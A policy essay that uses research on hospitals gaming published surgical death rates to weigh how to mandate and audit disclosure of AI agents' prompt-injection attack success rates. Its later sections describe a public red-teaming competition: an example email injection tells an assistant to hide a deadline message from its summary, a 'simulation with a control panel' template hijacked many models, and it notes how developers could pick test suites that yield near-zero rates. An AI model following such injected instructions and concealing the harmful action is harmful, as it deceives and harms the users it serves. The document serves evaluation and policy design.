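A developer is more likely to distort its attack success rate if publishing a bad one would hurt it. In New York, publishing bad surgical results hurt hospitals less than one might expect. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State … report-card system* (2006), by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein, examined the state's report cards on heart bypass surgery from 1989 to 2002. Patients who used the latest report to pick a top-performing surgeon or hospital were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the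 bottom quarter. Yet surgeons and hospitals didn't go on to gain market share after good results or lose it after bad ones.

Doctors who refer patients to surgeons also made little use of the figures. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) reports a survey of New York cardiologists in 2011, after 20 years of publication. Although 94% knew about the report cards, only 25% said the cards had a moderate or substantial influence on their referrals, and 71% hadn't discussed them with any patient.

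However, NBER's *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality* describes research in which an average-sized hospital lost about 10% of its bypass operations after the state flagged its death rate as high. The whole decline was among healthier patients, who presumably had more time to choose a hospital. Jha and Epstein may have missed such an effect because they looked at performance in general, while a flag applies to a few hospitals and is easy to understand. Surgeons leaving the flagged hospitals could also explain part of the decline.

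Individual surgeons faced more serious consequences. According to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*, 20% of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass operations in New York after a report came out, compared with 5% of the rest. Jha and Epstein tried to contact the 31 who had left. Of those they traced, nine were still doing bypass surgery in other states, nine had retired and seven had taken non-clinical jobs. Of the 18 who answered questions about why they left, 10 said the report card played no part. The leavers' median age was 61, so some would have retired soon anyway, and surgeons with poor results may have been more likely to leave even before publication. Even so, Epstein told the Commonwealth Fund (*Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings Study*, 2006) that wrongly labelling surgeons as poor performers would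 be extremely disruptive.

Surgeons therefore had reasons to worry about their figures and to turn away risky cases, even though few patients read the reports. A developer might likewise choose an easier test because its managers fear an embarrassing headline, even if a bad result would not lose it any customers.

Concern about one's own standing can also lead to real improvement. Jonathan Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, studied surgeons in Pennsylvania after the state introduced report cards. He estimated how much each surgeon stood to gain or lose from patients' reactions, and separated the effect of that incentive from the effect of learning something new about their own performance. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the new information as to profit. They already knew how many of their patients died, but the report cards let them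 compare their risk-adjusted results with those of their colleagues.

Developers would learn something similar only if the figures were comparable. A company that tests by its own method knows its own rate before publication, and it learns very little from a rival's rate on a different test. Publication is therefore more likely to produce the kind of improvement Kolstad found if every company has to use the same method.

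### Who would read injection figures

Corporate buyers would probably put more pressure on developers than patients put on surgeons. A patient needs one operation, often soon, and usually goes where a cardiologist suggests. A company choosing an agent for thousands of employees has months to decide and may have its own security team. It could also write a limit into its purchasing rules. If large customers considered only agents with attack success rates below 5%, a developer whose agent had a 5.5% rate at 15 attempts per scenario would be strongly tempted to report the rate at ten attempts.

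Insurers that cover losses from hijacked agents would use the figure similarly, but they would be harder to fool for long because they would see claims. They could learn which developers' low rates went with low losses. Patients never checked hospitals' published death rates in this way.

Regulators can demand the records behind a figure, which buyers usually can't. But regulators' influence depends on the penalty. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Stanford Law School suggests may be trivial for large developers. A developer might then worry more about the publicity than the fine.

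Journalists are likely to compare success rates from different attack suites, because a ranking is easier to write than an explanation of how the suites differ. Developers also know that a result of zero makes a much better story than 8.5% on a difficult test.

Attackers would also read the published figures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that details of safeguards and how developers test them could expose weaknesses, and that developers may be reluctant to disclose results suggesting their safeguards are inadequate. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive lay behind a refusal to publish. The security argument may also be getting weaker. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which concerns software flaws in general, argues that as AI makes searching for flaws almost free, attackers will find them with or without disclosure. Attackers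 can already try a few hundred injections on a public agent themselves instead of relying on the developer's figure.

### The case for a mandate

Selective figures from developers who now publish nothing could still be an improvement. A mandate would require them to run some test, and even an easy one might reveal a weakness that nobody at the company had looked for.

Voluntary publication may also decline as competition increases. Andrews's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that Anthropic, in supporting SB 53, argued that without the law developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The argument is reasonable, although Anthropic benefits from a rule that makes rivals do what it already does. A developer that publishes a bad result while its rivals publish nothing may lose customers to worse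 agents. The own-method mandate would relieve only part of this pressure, because rivals could still publish better-looking results from easier tests.

Food labelling gives some reason to be optimistic about compulsion. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which makers of healthier products labelled them voluntarily, but makers of less healthy ones often didn't until labels became compulsory. These labels revealed the bad attributes and changed what people bought. Publishing restaurants' hygiene grades also improved their practices. But in both cases businesses had to report the same things in the same way, and restaurants didn't inspect their own kitchens.

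Incomplete information can help buyers as well. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people could make each decision themselves or hand it to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of which were poor. Telling them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the poor systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Even when people were given both facts, they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The accuracy scores were all true and measured in the same way, so the experiment supports publishing a limited but uniform injection figure and offers little support for figures that developers have selected themselves.

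*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working inside AI companies, notes that companies may be more willing to host an assessment if less of it becomes public. But if nothing becomes public, outsiders can't judge the assessment and the company faces no public pressure to fix any problems it found. A law could make the test compulsory, so that developers couldn't avoid bad results by declining to test, but it would need to specify the test closely enough that they couldn't comply by running an easy one.

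Outsiders can check a published figure even if it is flattering. When an outside researcher hijacked Claude Code, readers could see from the earlier result of 0.00% that the commissioned test had missed something. Without that figure, the attack would still have revealed a weakness in Claude Code, but readers could not have used it to judge how well anyone had looked for that weakness.

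## Which countermeasures worked in healthcare

Publishing death rates can lead doctors to refuse the sickest patients, and can lead to records that overstate patients' risk. Health officials have tried several remedies. For a few, researchers have measured whether doctors then treated more of the sickest patients. For others, the evidence shows only that the figures became more accurate. Some other remedies have been recommended but not yet tried.

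### Removing patients in shock from the figures

The best natural experiment began in 2006, when New York stopped counting some angioplasty patients in cardiogenic shock. Officials worried that doctors were refusing these patients to protect their results. The change was a trial at first and became permanent in 2008.

McCabe and colleagues (2016) studied the hospital records of 45,977 people who had a heart attack with shock between 2002 and 2012, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI*. About a quarter were in New York and the rest in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey. The records included people who never had an angioplasty.

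| Change after 2006, adjusted for patients' condition | New York | Comparison states |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having an angioplasty | +28% | +9% |
| Risk of dying in hospital | −24% | −9% |

Relative to the other states, the chance of an angioplasty rose by about 17% (1.28 ÷ 1.09) and the risk of death fell by about 16%.

The extra angioplasties probably didn't cause the whole fall in deaths, even if each one saved a life. If 31 in every 100 patients had the procedure before the change, a 17% rise would add about five more. If 40 in 100 had been dying, a 16% fall would mean six or seven fewer deaths.

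Changes in recording may be part of the answer. Once patients in shock could be excluded from the figures, doctors had a reason to record shock in milder cases. Suppose that of 100 patients in shock, 31 have an angioplasty and 40 die. Doctors then start recording shock in ten milder patients, all of whom would have had an angioplasty anyway and one of whom dies. Now 41 of 110 patients have had an angioplasty and 41 have died, or 37% in each case. The angioplasty rate appears to have risen by a fifth and the death rate to have fallen by 7%, although nobody's care has changed. McCabe and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, which should have removed some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

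A second study, *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016), is less encouraging. It matched patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan, which has no public reporting. In the table, "invasive management" means an angioplasty, a bypass or a catheter examination of the heart's arteries.

| Heart-attack patients in shock | 2002–05 | 2006–07 | 2008–11 |
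|---|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty, New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Angioplasty, Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
| Any invasive management, New York | 59.7% | 70.9% | 73.8% |
| Any invasive management, Michigan | 64.4% | 80.5% | 78.6% |

Angioplasty rates rose in New York, but they rose more in Michigan, where the rules hadn't changed. The gap between the states grew from 10 to 17 percentage points. These figures alone give no reason to think the exclusion helped.

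The two studies found similar increases in angioplasty in New York, of 28% and 31%. The increases elsewhere differed much more, at 40% in Michigan but only 9% across McCabe's comparison states. One of those states, Massachusetts, also published results, which may have held its rate down. But that can't fully explain the difference, because Bangalore and colleagues got largely similar results when they compared New York with New Jersey or California.

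McCabe's study deserves more weight because it was much larger. Bangalore and colleagues had only 2,126 matched patients, and the difference between the increases in New York and Michigan could be due to chance. Doctors' accounts also suggest that the exclusion helped. *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions* (Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt, 2018) cites a survey in which New York's angioplasty doctors said they had become more willing to treat patients with refractory shock, which persists despite treatment, after the state excluded these patients. *High-Risk Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in Public Reporting States* (Wadhera, Anderson and Yeh, 2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the exclusion had made doctors less reluctant, though not enough to solve the problem. That seems right, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

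### Why New York still treated fewer patients in shock

Both studies found that New York's angioplasty rate stayed below that of other states. Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016) reports that Bangalore blamed the strictness of the exclusion more than any lingering stigma. Doctors had to prove that the patient was already in shock before the procedure began, so a death still counted if the patient's condition was borderline or got worse during the procedure.

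The figures for invasive management fit this explanation. By 2008–11, doctors in New York were nearly as likely as those in Michigan to take some invasive step, but only 55% of the New York patients who had one got an angioplasty, compared with 74% in Michigan. Many New York doctors apparently examined the arteries but didn't go on to angioplasty, the procedure that the state reported. Some of their patients had bypass surgery instead, which accounts for part of the difference.

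A looser definition would reassure doctors but make the exclusion easier to abuse. This trade-off is hard to avoid when a diagnosis removes a patient from the figures, as also happened in American nursing homes.

New York's exclusion covers only refractory shock, and some doctors wanted the state to exclude other patients in shock. Healio (2017) reports an analysis of the state's data in which including patients in shock did not significantly affect the risk-adjusted death rates of hospitals or doctors. If so, the risk model was already adjusting roughly correctly for these patients. An exclusion could still be worth having if it reassures doctors who distrust the model.

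Excluding patients also prevents the public from seeing how well doctors treat them. *Nonpublic Internal Reporting of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Outcomes* (Altin and Ybarra, 2022) reports that the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions supports publishing death rates both with and without high-risk patients. This would keep the excluded deaths visible, but it might also revive the fear that the exclusion was supposed to remove. The society's recommendation isn't evidence that this would work.

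### The cardiac-arrest exclusion

In 2010 New York also stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. In *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017) studied 26,379 people who had a heart attack and a cardiac arrest between 2003 and 2013, 5,619 of them in New York. They found that the change had no significant effect on the use of angioplasty. Before the change, New Yorkers were 21% less likely to have one than patients in the comparison states, and afterwards they were 18% less likely. Deaths in hospital didn't fall significantly faster in New York either.

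The coma exclusion, unlike the shock exclusion, showed no clear effect, most likely because it was too narrow for this study to detect one. Strom and colleagues looked at everyone with a heart attack and a cardiac arrest, but the state excluded only selected patients in a coma. If a quarter of the patients qualified, and the exclusion raised their chance of an angioplasty by 17%, as the shock exclusion seems to have done, the rate for the whole group would rise by only about 4%. Strom and colleagues found almost exactly that change (0.82 ÷ 0.79 = 1.04), but it is too small to distinguish from chance. Their result is roughly compatible with anything from a 7% fall to a 16% rise.

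Doctors may also have had medical reasons to hold back. A patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest may have brain damage that no heart procedure can repair, so a doctor might decline to perform one even without public reporting. This can't fully explain New York's lower rate, though, because doctors in the other states faced the same medical question.

Neither exclusion ended the refusals. *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 2018) describes a survey, taken years after both exclusions, in which doctors in New York and Massachusetts still admitted to refusals, although some may have been remembering earlier cases. According to Wang and colleagues, 59% of respondents also said that colleagues had pressed them to avoid risky procedures.

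### Publishing hospitals' results but not doctors'

New York later went further by dropping emergency angioplasties from individual doctors' figures while keeping them in hospitals' figures. The change began with a report due at the end of 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports*. Emergencies include patients who have had a heart attack or cardiac arrest in the previous 24 hours and patients in non-refractory shock. The state was responding to concerns about refusals and upcoding, and planned to watch for unintended consequences over four years.

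Massachusetts keeps all individual angioplasty results out of public view. Mass-DAC's *Adult Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (2015) explains that the state still collects them. If a doctor's death rate is higher than expected and a committee of experts has serious concerns, it tells the doctor's hospital and the state licensing board. (Mass-DAC is the Harvard centre that analyses the data for the state.)

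Publishing death rates by hospital instead of by doctor should ease the fear of bad luck, since a few deaths change a hospital's rate much less than one doctor's. But doctors can still face pressure to avoid risky patients. When Massachusetts publicly identified hospitals with too many deaths, those hospitals ended up with lower-risk patients, even though the tables didn't name any doctors. The colleagues who pressed doctors to avoid risky procedures may have worried about the hospital's rate as well as the doctor's.

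### Auditing the records

Exclusions and extra credit for risk both depend on honest records, so states audit those records. *Impact of Independent Data Adjudication on Hospital-Specific Estimates of Risk-Adjusted Mortality* (Zelevinsky, Lovett and Normand, 2011) is the best evaluation of these audits. It covers 15,721 hospital admissions for angioplasty in Massachusetts in the year to September 2006. A committee checked 864 entries that marked patients as high-risk and changed 201 of them.

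| Entry in the record | Number checked | Moved to a lower risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 321 | 97 (30%) |
| Salvage | 56 | 24 (43%) |
| Emergency | 478 | 73 (15%) |

Nearly all of the changes lowered the patient's recorded risk. The committee checked only high-risk entries, so most corrections could only lower the risk. The audit would have missed a patient in shock whom the hospital had recorded as stable. It shows that many high-risk labels did not meet the state's definitions, but not whether hospitals had exaggerated on purpose.

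The corrections had little effect on the published results. The audit lowered the predicted risk for 30 of the 241 patients who died. Hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates were similar with the original and corrected data, and no hospital was a statistical outlier in either case. However, more hospitals came close to being flagged as outliers with the corrected data. An audit may therefore matter most for the few hospitals near that threshold.

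Audits might also deter hospitals from exaggerating, but Zelevinsky and colleagues couldn't measure this. They compared the same year's records before and after correction, and the hospitals knew the state's rules when they submitted those records. To measure deterrence, researchers would need records from hospitals that expected no audit. According to Wang and colleagues, surveys show that many angioplasty doctors still consider upcoding quite common, so any deterrent effect is probably incomplete.

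By 2013 the Massachusetts audit had become elaborate. Reviewers requested 506 records from 24 hospitals, including those of every patient who had died or was recorded as being in shock, and they made 233 changes. For patients who had died, they also obtained video of the procedure, which can reveal exaggeration in the doctor's notes.

Massachusetts also checked for missing patients. It compared the hospitals' submissions with a separate database of hospital admissions and found that ten of about 12,000 angioplasties had not been reported. It then searched official death records and found no unreported deaths in hospital. Hospitals were evidently not keeping many patients out of the data altogether, at least in a year when they knew someone would check.

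This takes a lot of work. The reviewers were 21 doctors and four data managers, all volunteers from the hospitals under audit, and they held many late-night meetings. They understood the cases well but shared an interest in lenient rules. Hospitals could appeal any change.

New York uses a different audit in its separate programme for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the New York State Department of Health's *Data Audit*, the state takes a small sample of records from every hospital each quarter, including hospitals with few patients. If the state picks the records at random, the sample can show how common errors are and whether hospitals leave out illnesses as well as add them. The Massachusetts method finds more of the errors that could make a hospital look better. A state could use both, estimating the overall error rate from a small random sample and checking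 all the entries that affect the figures most.

Some countermeasures require almost no extra resources. The British risk model described in *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* treats most unrecorded risk factors as absent, so a hospital that leaves "diabetes" blank gets no credit for treating a diabetic patient. This gives hospitals a reason to record risk factors, but it doesn't discourage them from exaggerating those risks.

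In January 2023, US Medicare administrators said they would audit whether nursing homes could support their schizophrenia diagnoses, and would cut the public star ratings of those that couldn't. The penalty suits the offence, but it could also make some homes reluctant to record genuine schizophrenia or to admit people who have it. It is not yet clear whether the policy reduced false diagnoses.

### Giving doctors credit for extreme risk

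A state can improve its predictions for the sickest patients instead of excluding them. In 2006 a group of doctors advised Massachusetts to record three features that its angioplasty data had left out: coma on arrival, mechanical or drug support for the circulation during the procedure, and resuscitation still under way when the procedure began. The state called these "compassionate use" cases.

Resnic, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Improvement in mortality risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*, tested the change on 5,588 admissions for shock or STEMI, a severe type of heart attack. Only 96 patients, or 1.7%, had any of the three features, but 69.8% of them died. By that count, they accounted for about a fifth of all deaths in the group.

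Doctors had reason to fear treating these patients. In England and Wales, 29.3% of angioplasty patients in shock died within 30 days, so a risk model that accounted only for shock might predict about three deaths among ten such patients. If all ten were also being resuscitated, about seven might die, and the doctor would appear to have lost four patients through poor care. With the new variable, the model would predict about seven deaths, and a doctor with average results would not appear to have given poor care.

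Adding the variable improved the model on a common measure, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. This probability rose from 0.87 to 0.90. The gain was modest overall but concentrated among the patients whom doctors were most tempted to refuse. Resnic and colleagues hoped the improvement would give people more confidence in the figures. They tested only the predictions, so it is unknown whether doctors accepted more patients as a result.

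Later figures are hard to interpret. In the year to September 2013, 4.0% of patients with shock or STEMI counted as compassionate use, more than twice the earlier share, and 58.5% of those compassionate-use patients died. Doctors may have become willing to treat more people in desperate condition, which was the aim. They may also have applied the label to patients who were less ill. Or the label may have changed, since a committee revised the definition every year and by then it included extremely dangerous anatomy. Reviewers rejected 19% of hospitals' 163 claims that year, so there was clearly some temptation to overuse the label.

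Massachusetts also allowed a few exclusions for patients who had an extremely dangerous feature that the risk model missed and for whom angioplasty was the best or only chance of survival. Hospitals submitted 19 cases in 2013, and reviewers accepted fewer than 11. The survival condition is sensible because it protects doctors who attempt a necessary rescue without also protecting those who attempt a pointless procedure.

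The state also reports patients with shock or STEMI separately from everyone else. Their death rate in 2013 was 5.27%, compared with 0.53% for other patients, so a combined rate would hide a large difference. But separating the groups leaves few deaths to compare. The lower-risk group had 50 deaths across 24 hospitals, or about two each. A hospital that should expect two deaths will have at least four about 14% of the time by chance, so the figures can't reliably identify even a hospital that is twice as dangerous as average. The state found no hospital worse than expected in either group.

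### Counting deaths after discharge

If a state counts only deaths in hospital, a hospital can lower its published death rate by sending dying patients elsewhere. Suppose 15 of a hospital's 1,000 patients die within 30 days, 10 of them before discharge. If the hospital moves three of those 10 to a hospice shortly before they die, its published rate falls from 1.0% to 0.7%, but its 30-day rate stays at 1.5%.

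In October 2014, Massachusetts began switching its angioplasty reports to deaths within 30 days. It first showed each hospital its own results privately and planned to publish them from March 2017. New York's angioplasty ratings also use 30-day deaths, according to Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York City. The National Quality Forum's *NQF-Endorsed Measures For Cardiovascular Conditions, Fall 2017* lists a separate 30-day measure for patients with STEMI or shock, combining the longer count with the separate reporting that Massachusetts uses.

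Another advantage of the British risk model is that hospitals don't have to report the deaths themselves. The researchers took them from national death records because hospitals' own reports of patient outcomes varied considerably in completeness and accuracy. Doctors also can't adjust the date on a death certificate the way they can stretch the definition of shock.

It is harder to say whether the longer count has changed anyone's behaviour. The case for it rests mostly on the reasoning above, and the Massachusetts search of death records suggests that hospitals were already accurately reporting deaths before discharge. The longer count also doesn't help patients whom doctors refuse. Tracing every patient can be slow and expensive. To save money, Massachusetts searched the national death index only for patients from other states, and the British team had to leave out Scotland and Northern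 Ireland because it couldn't track deaths there.

### Counting people whom nobody treated

Wang and colleagues recommend publishing results for everyone with a particular condition, whether or not they had an angioplasty. If a hospital reported deaths among all its heart-attack patients, refusing one of them an angioplasty would not remove that patient from the figure.

In one study, heart-attack patients who had an angioplasty in states with public reporting were less likely to die than similar patients elsewhere. But heart-attack patients as a whole were more likely to die in those states, because patients who didn't have the procedure did worse.

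This remedy addresses refusals more directly than the others, but in this case it has only been recommended. England's bowel cancer audit follows patients from diagnosis, which shows that a health service can collect the necessary data, but not what would happen if hospitals' published rates depended on that data.

Such a measure would also have weaknesses. A hospital could diagnose more mild heart attacks, which would add low-risk patients to its total, or try to avoid receiving very sick patients from other hospitals. It would also be harder to tell from a bad result who needed to improve, because a patient's survival depends on ambulance crews, emergency doctors and intensive care as well as the angioplasty. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the whole team would share responsibility.

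### Retiring measures that no longer distinguish anyone

The obvious remedy for "topped-out" measures, on which most doctors score near the maximum, is to retire them. Professional bodies do retire measures, but sometimes for other reasons. According to the American College of Cardiology's *New Coronary Artery Revascularization Clinical Performance and Quality Measures Released* (2023), a committee retired the 2013 performance measures for adults having angioplasty and revised others. It wanted its measures to reflect newer science, the complexity of care and the difficulty of collecting complete data. These are good reasons to replace old measures, but they aren't evidence that replacing them reduces gaming.

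The main risk of retiring a measure is that care gets worse once nobody is tracking it. Doctors might score highly because a good habit has become permanent, or because someone is checking. A regulator could keep collecting the retired measure from a small sample of doctors, without publishing their scores, and reinstate the measure if performance declined. Retirement also makes long-term progress harder to follow, so a few stable measures may be worth keeping even after most doctors do well on them.

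### Confidential feedback

The most drastic remedy is to stop publishing and show the results only to doctors and hospitals. Altin and Ybarra discuss a test of this by Kovach and colleagues, who studied 251,526 angioplasty patients in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system, which reports results internally. In 913 cases between 2010 and 2018, the patient suffered a major adverse event. Kovach and colleagues found no significant change in which patients doctors chose one, two or four weeks after these events. If the events had frightened doctors, they should have chosen safer patients.

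This suggests that confidential reporting doesn't make doctors avoid risk, but the study didn't include doctors whose results were public, and they might not have changed their habits in the four weeks after a bad outcome either. The analysis also left out about 10% of the patients because their data were incomplete. Altin and Ybarra point out that it is still unknown whether the VA's system improves care.

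Michigan provides some evidence that confidential feedback can improve care. Its hospitals send details of their angioplasties to a central team, which reports back to doctors and hospitals. *Reforming Cardiovascular Care in the United States towards High-Quality Care* describes how the team found that the risk of acute kidney failure was six times as high when the dose of contrast dye, which makes arteries visible on X-rays, exceeded a certain limit. Hospitals began calculating each patient's limit before the procedure, and significantly fewer patients then developed kidney failure that required dialysis. Probably no single hospital could have discovered this, because the complication is rare, and a published death rate wouldn't have revealed it either.

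Comparisons between Michigan and New York also give some support to confidential feedback. Fewer high-risk patients had an angioplasty in New York. New York's patients also had fewer adverse events, but that could be because their cases were easier. Wang and colleagues argue that Michigan's doctors are less afraid of difficult cases because they aren't publicly shamed. That is plausible, though the two states differ in other ways. Ontario's bypass results also favour confidential feedback, since they improved after confidential reports began but no further after publication.

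But confidential systems can fail badly when the people who see the results don't act on them. Leivaditis and colleagues describe the scandal at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, where concerns about excess deaths in children's heart surgery went unaddressed for years. The public inquiry recommended releasing results for individual consultants because professional self-regulation had failed. Michigan's programme suggests that a committed group of hospitals can make good use of private data, but if nothing is public, patients can't distinguish those hospitals from ones that lack that commitment, as Bristol did.

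### The remedies compared

The table first lists the remedies with some measured effect, then those whose effect on doctors or hospitals is still mainly a matter of argument.

| Remedy | Problem addressed | Evidence | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude patients in shock | Refusals | Measured: angioplasty rose 28%, against 9% elsewhere, and deaths fell 24%, against 9%. A smaller study found no gain relative to Michigan | Doctors can overstate shock, and the public can't see results for excluded patients |
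| Exclude some cardiac-arrest patients | Refusals | Measured: no detectable change, perhaps because the exclusion was narrow | As above, for fewer patients |
| Confidential feedback | Fear of publicity | Measured: no change in VA doctors' choices after bad outcomes, and less severe kidney failure in Michigan | Outsiders can't tell whether anyone acts on bad results |
| Audit high-risk entries | Upcoding | Measured for accuracy: 201 of 864 entries changed, with little effect on published rates. Deterrence is unknown | Heavy workload, and an audit of notes misses exaggeration in the notes |
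| Add a compassionate-use variable | Risks missing from the model | Measured for accuracy: a modest improvement in predictions. Effect on refusals is unknown | Another label that hospitals can overuse |
| Drop emergencies from doctors' own figures | Refusals and upcoding | Adopted in New York, with a four-year assessment planned | Hides some poor individual results |
| Penalise unsupported schizophrenia diagnoses | False exclusions | Adopted for nursing homes, with an unclear effect on diagnoses | May discourage genuine diagnoses or admissions |
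| Count deaths at 30 days | Deaths moved outside the hospital | Adopted, mainly because of the reasoning and more reliable death records | Slower and costlier, and doesn't help refused patients |
| Report everyone with the condition | Refusals hidden from the figures | Recommended. Studies show what figures for treated patients miss | Hospitals can add mild cases, and responsibility is less clear |
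| Retire measures on which nearly everyone scores well | Uninformative scores | Recommended, with little evidence on gaming | Care may slip unnoticed, and long-term comparisons end |

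## Which countermeasures would carry over to agent testing

Of the remedies tried in healthcare, excluding the riskiest patients from the figures has the best evidence of reducing refusals to treat, but its equivalent in agent testing would do more harm than good. Some remedies that healthcare has barely tried would work better for agents, because testers can repeat an attack under identical conditions and software can record every attempt.

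### Hard attacks on a separate line

New York's exclusion of patients in shock made sense because an angioplasty could save their lives whether or not the state counted the result. That reason doesn't apply to injection tests, which have no patients to protect. If developers could leave out the hardest attacks, buyers would see a success rate only for attacks that a competent attacker wouldn't bother to use.

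However, the fear that led to the exclusion does carry over. A developer that expects skilled attackers to succeed may decide not to hire any. Massachusetts reports its sickest angioplasty patients separately, and reporting hard attacks separately might ease that fear without hiding the results.

Reporting a separate success rate for attacks that are hard to resist would stop developers from diluting those results with easy attacks, which would lower a combined rate but not the separate one.

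When Massachusetts reported risk groups separately, its lower-risk group had too few deaths to compare hospitals. An agent tester who has too few attempts to make a comparison can run more.

For the same reason, the case for copying New York's decision to drop emergencies from individual doctors' figures is weak. One doctor's rate depends heavily on luck, so publishing the hospital's rate can be fairer. The equivalent for agents would be one rate for a whole company, which could hide a weak model behind a strong one. Testers can instead reduce the role of luck in each model's rate by running more attempts.

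Massachusetts also used its risk model to give doctors credit for treating patients in desperate condition. Developers would not need similar credit for hard attacks if every agent were tested against the same attacks.

### A required list, with the blanks shown

Researchers have recommended that hospitals report deaths among all their heart-attack patients, including those who never had an angioplasty. For agents, the law would list the surfaces and models that each developer must cover. A sensible list would include every model on sale and every feature through which the agent reads content from strangers. As with hospitals, a developer can't improve its figure by leaving out a product if the product still appears in the table.

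The benchmarking consortium MLCommons already shows where some results are missing. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a results page for its general safety test, has an "Opt Out" list that names systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, which had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results. Anthropic also left a result blank in the Opus 5 system card and explained in a footnote that a public contest to attack the model was still being set up.

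A developer that leaves a result blank should also have to mark it "not tested" or "tested but not published". Otherwise, readers can't distinguish developers that withheld bad results from those that never tested. Some developers might lie, but making a false statement to a regulator is riskier than leaving a result blank.

The list also has to identify exactly which system each result covers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* treats a system as one fixed configuration, including its filters and settings, and counts any change that affects its operation as a new system. That definition is clear, but developers update agents so often that they couldn't repeat every test after every change. With a version number and a date, buyers could at least see how old each result was.

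### Longer follow-up and complete logs

Counting deaths for 30 days instead of until discharge stops hospitals from lowering their reported death rates by discharging dying patients. Agent testers could similarly keep monitoring an agent after it reads an injection, because some injections take effect only after a later trigger. Software can check whether the agent transferred money or sent an email, much as national records show which patients have died. Longer tests cost more, and testers still have to decide when to stop.

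Auditors would inspect test logs instead of hospital records. They would focus on entries that favour the developer, checking a sample of the attacks scored as failures and every run the developer threw out. Test logs leave less room for exaggeration than a doctor's notes because they record the agent's actions, and the auditor can replay a doubtful attack. Illinois's audit law already gives auditors unredacted documents, so a legislature could extend that access to these logs.

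Unpublished runs are harder to find. A developer might run the same attack suite on ten versions of its filters and publish the best result, or run its harshest tests on a computer that keeps no log. Massachusetts looked for missing patients by comparing hospitals' submissions with a separate admissions database. An auditor could compare a developer's logs with testing firms' invoices. This would miss tests that the developer's own staff wrote and ran, so audits will be more reliable when someone outside the company holds the attacks.

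### One competition, 13 models

Any number of agents can face the same attack, whereas surgeons can't all operate on the same patient. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that came close to testing agents this way. Gray Swan ran it over three weeks, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000.

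In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes a marketing email that tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, attackers generally had to make the agent take the harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing the attack. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model.

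| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, concealed or not | about 2% | about 16% |

These two models had the lowest and highest success rates per attempt. The last row is approximate, and its Claude figure is Claude's success rate divided by the share of harmful actions that the agent also concealed (0.5% ÷ 23.7%). Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's if the attack has to stay hidden, but only about eight times if it doesn't. A common test would still involve choices like this, but they would be the same for everyone.

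The organisers hid the models' names so participants couldn't target a particular company, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. Participants could still choose where to spend their effort and reuse attacks that had worked elsewhere. Most models ran without "thinking", but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their filters. The rates therefore describe models under test conditions rather than finished products.

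Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which harmful action to cause. Few real attackers know that much. But participants couldn't adjust their approach midway through a task, so the rates don't cover attacks that build up over several exchanges.

The competition also gave developers a form of confidential feedback. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that developers received the attacks on their own models and on open models, while the two government institutes received everything. The combined data showed that one template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single developer might have found the template but could hardly have known how widely it worked. Michigan's finding on contrast dye likewise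 depended on combining data from many hospitals.

### The benchmark built from it

Gray Swan kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba.

Attacks that had worked on a strong model transferred to other models more reliably than attacks that had worked on a weak one. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had worked on Qwen's model succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. A developer with a strong model could therefore get a rate near zero by building its test suite from attacks that had worked on a weak model, and could still truthfully say that every attack in the suite had hijacked a real model.

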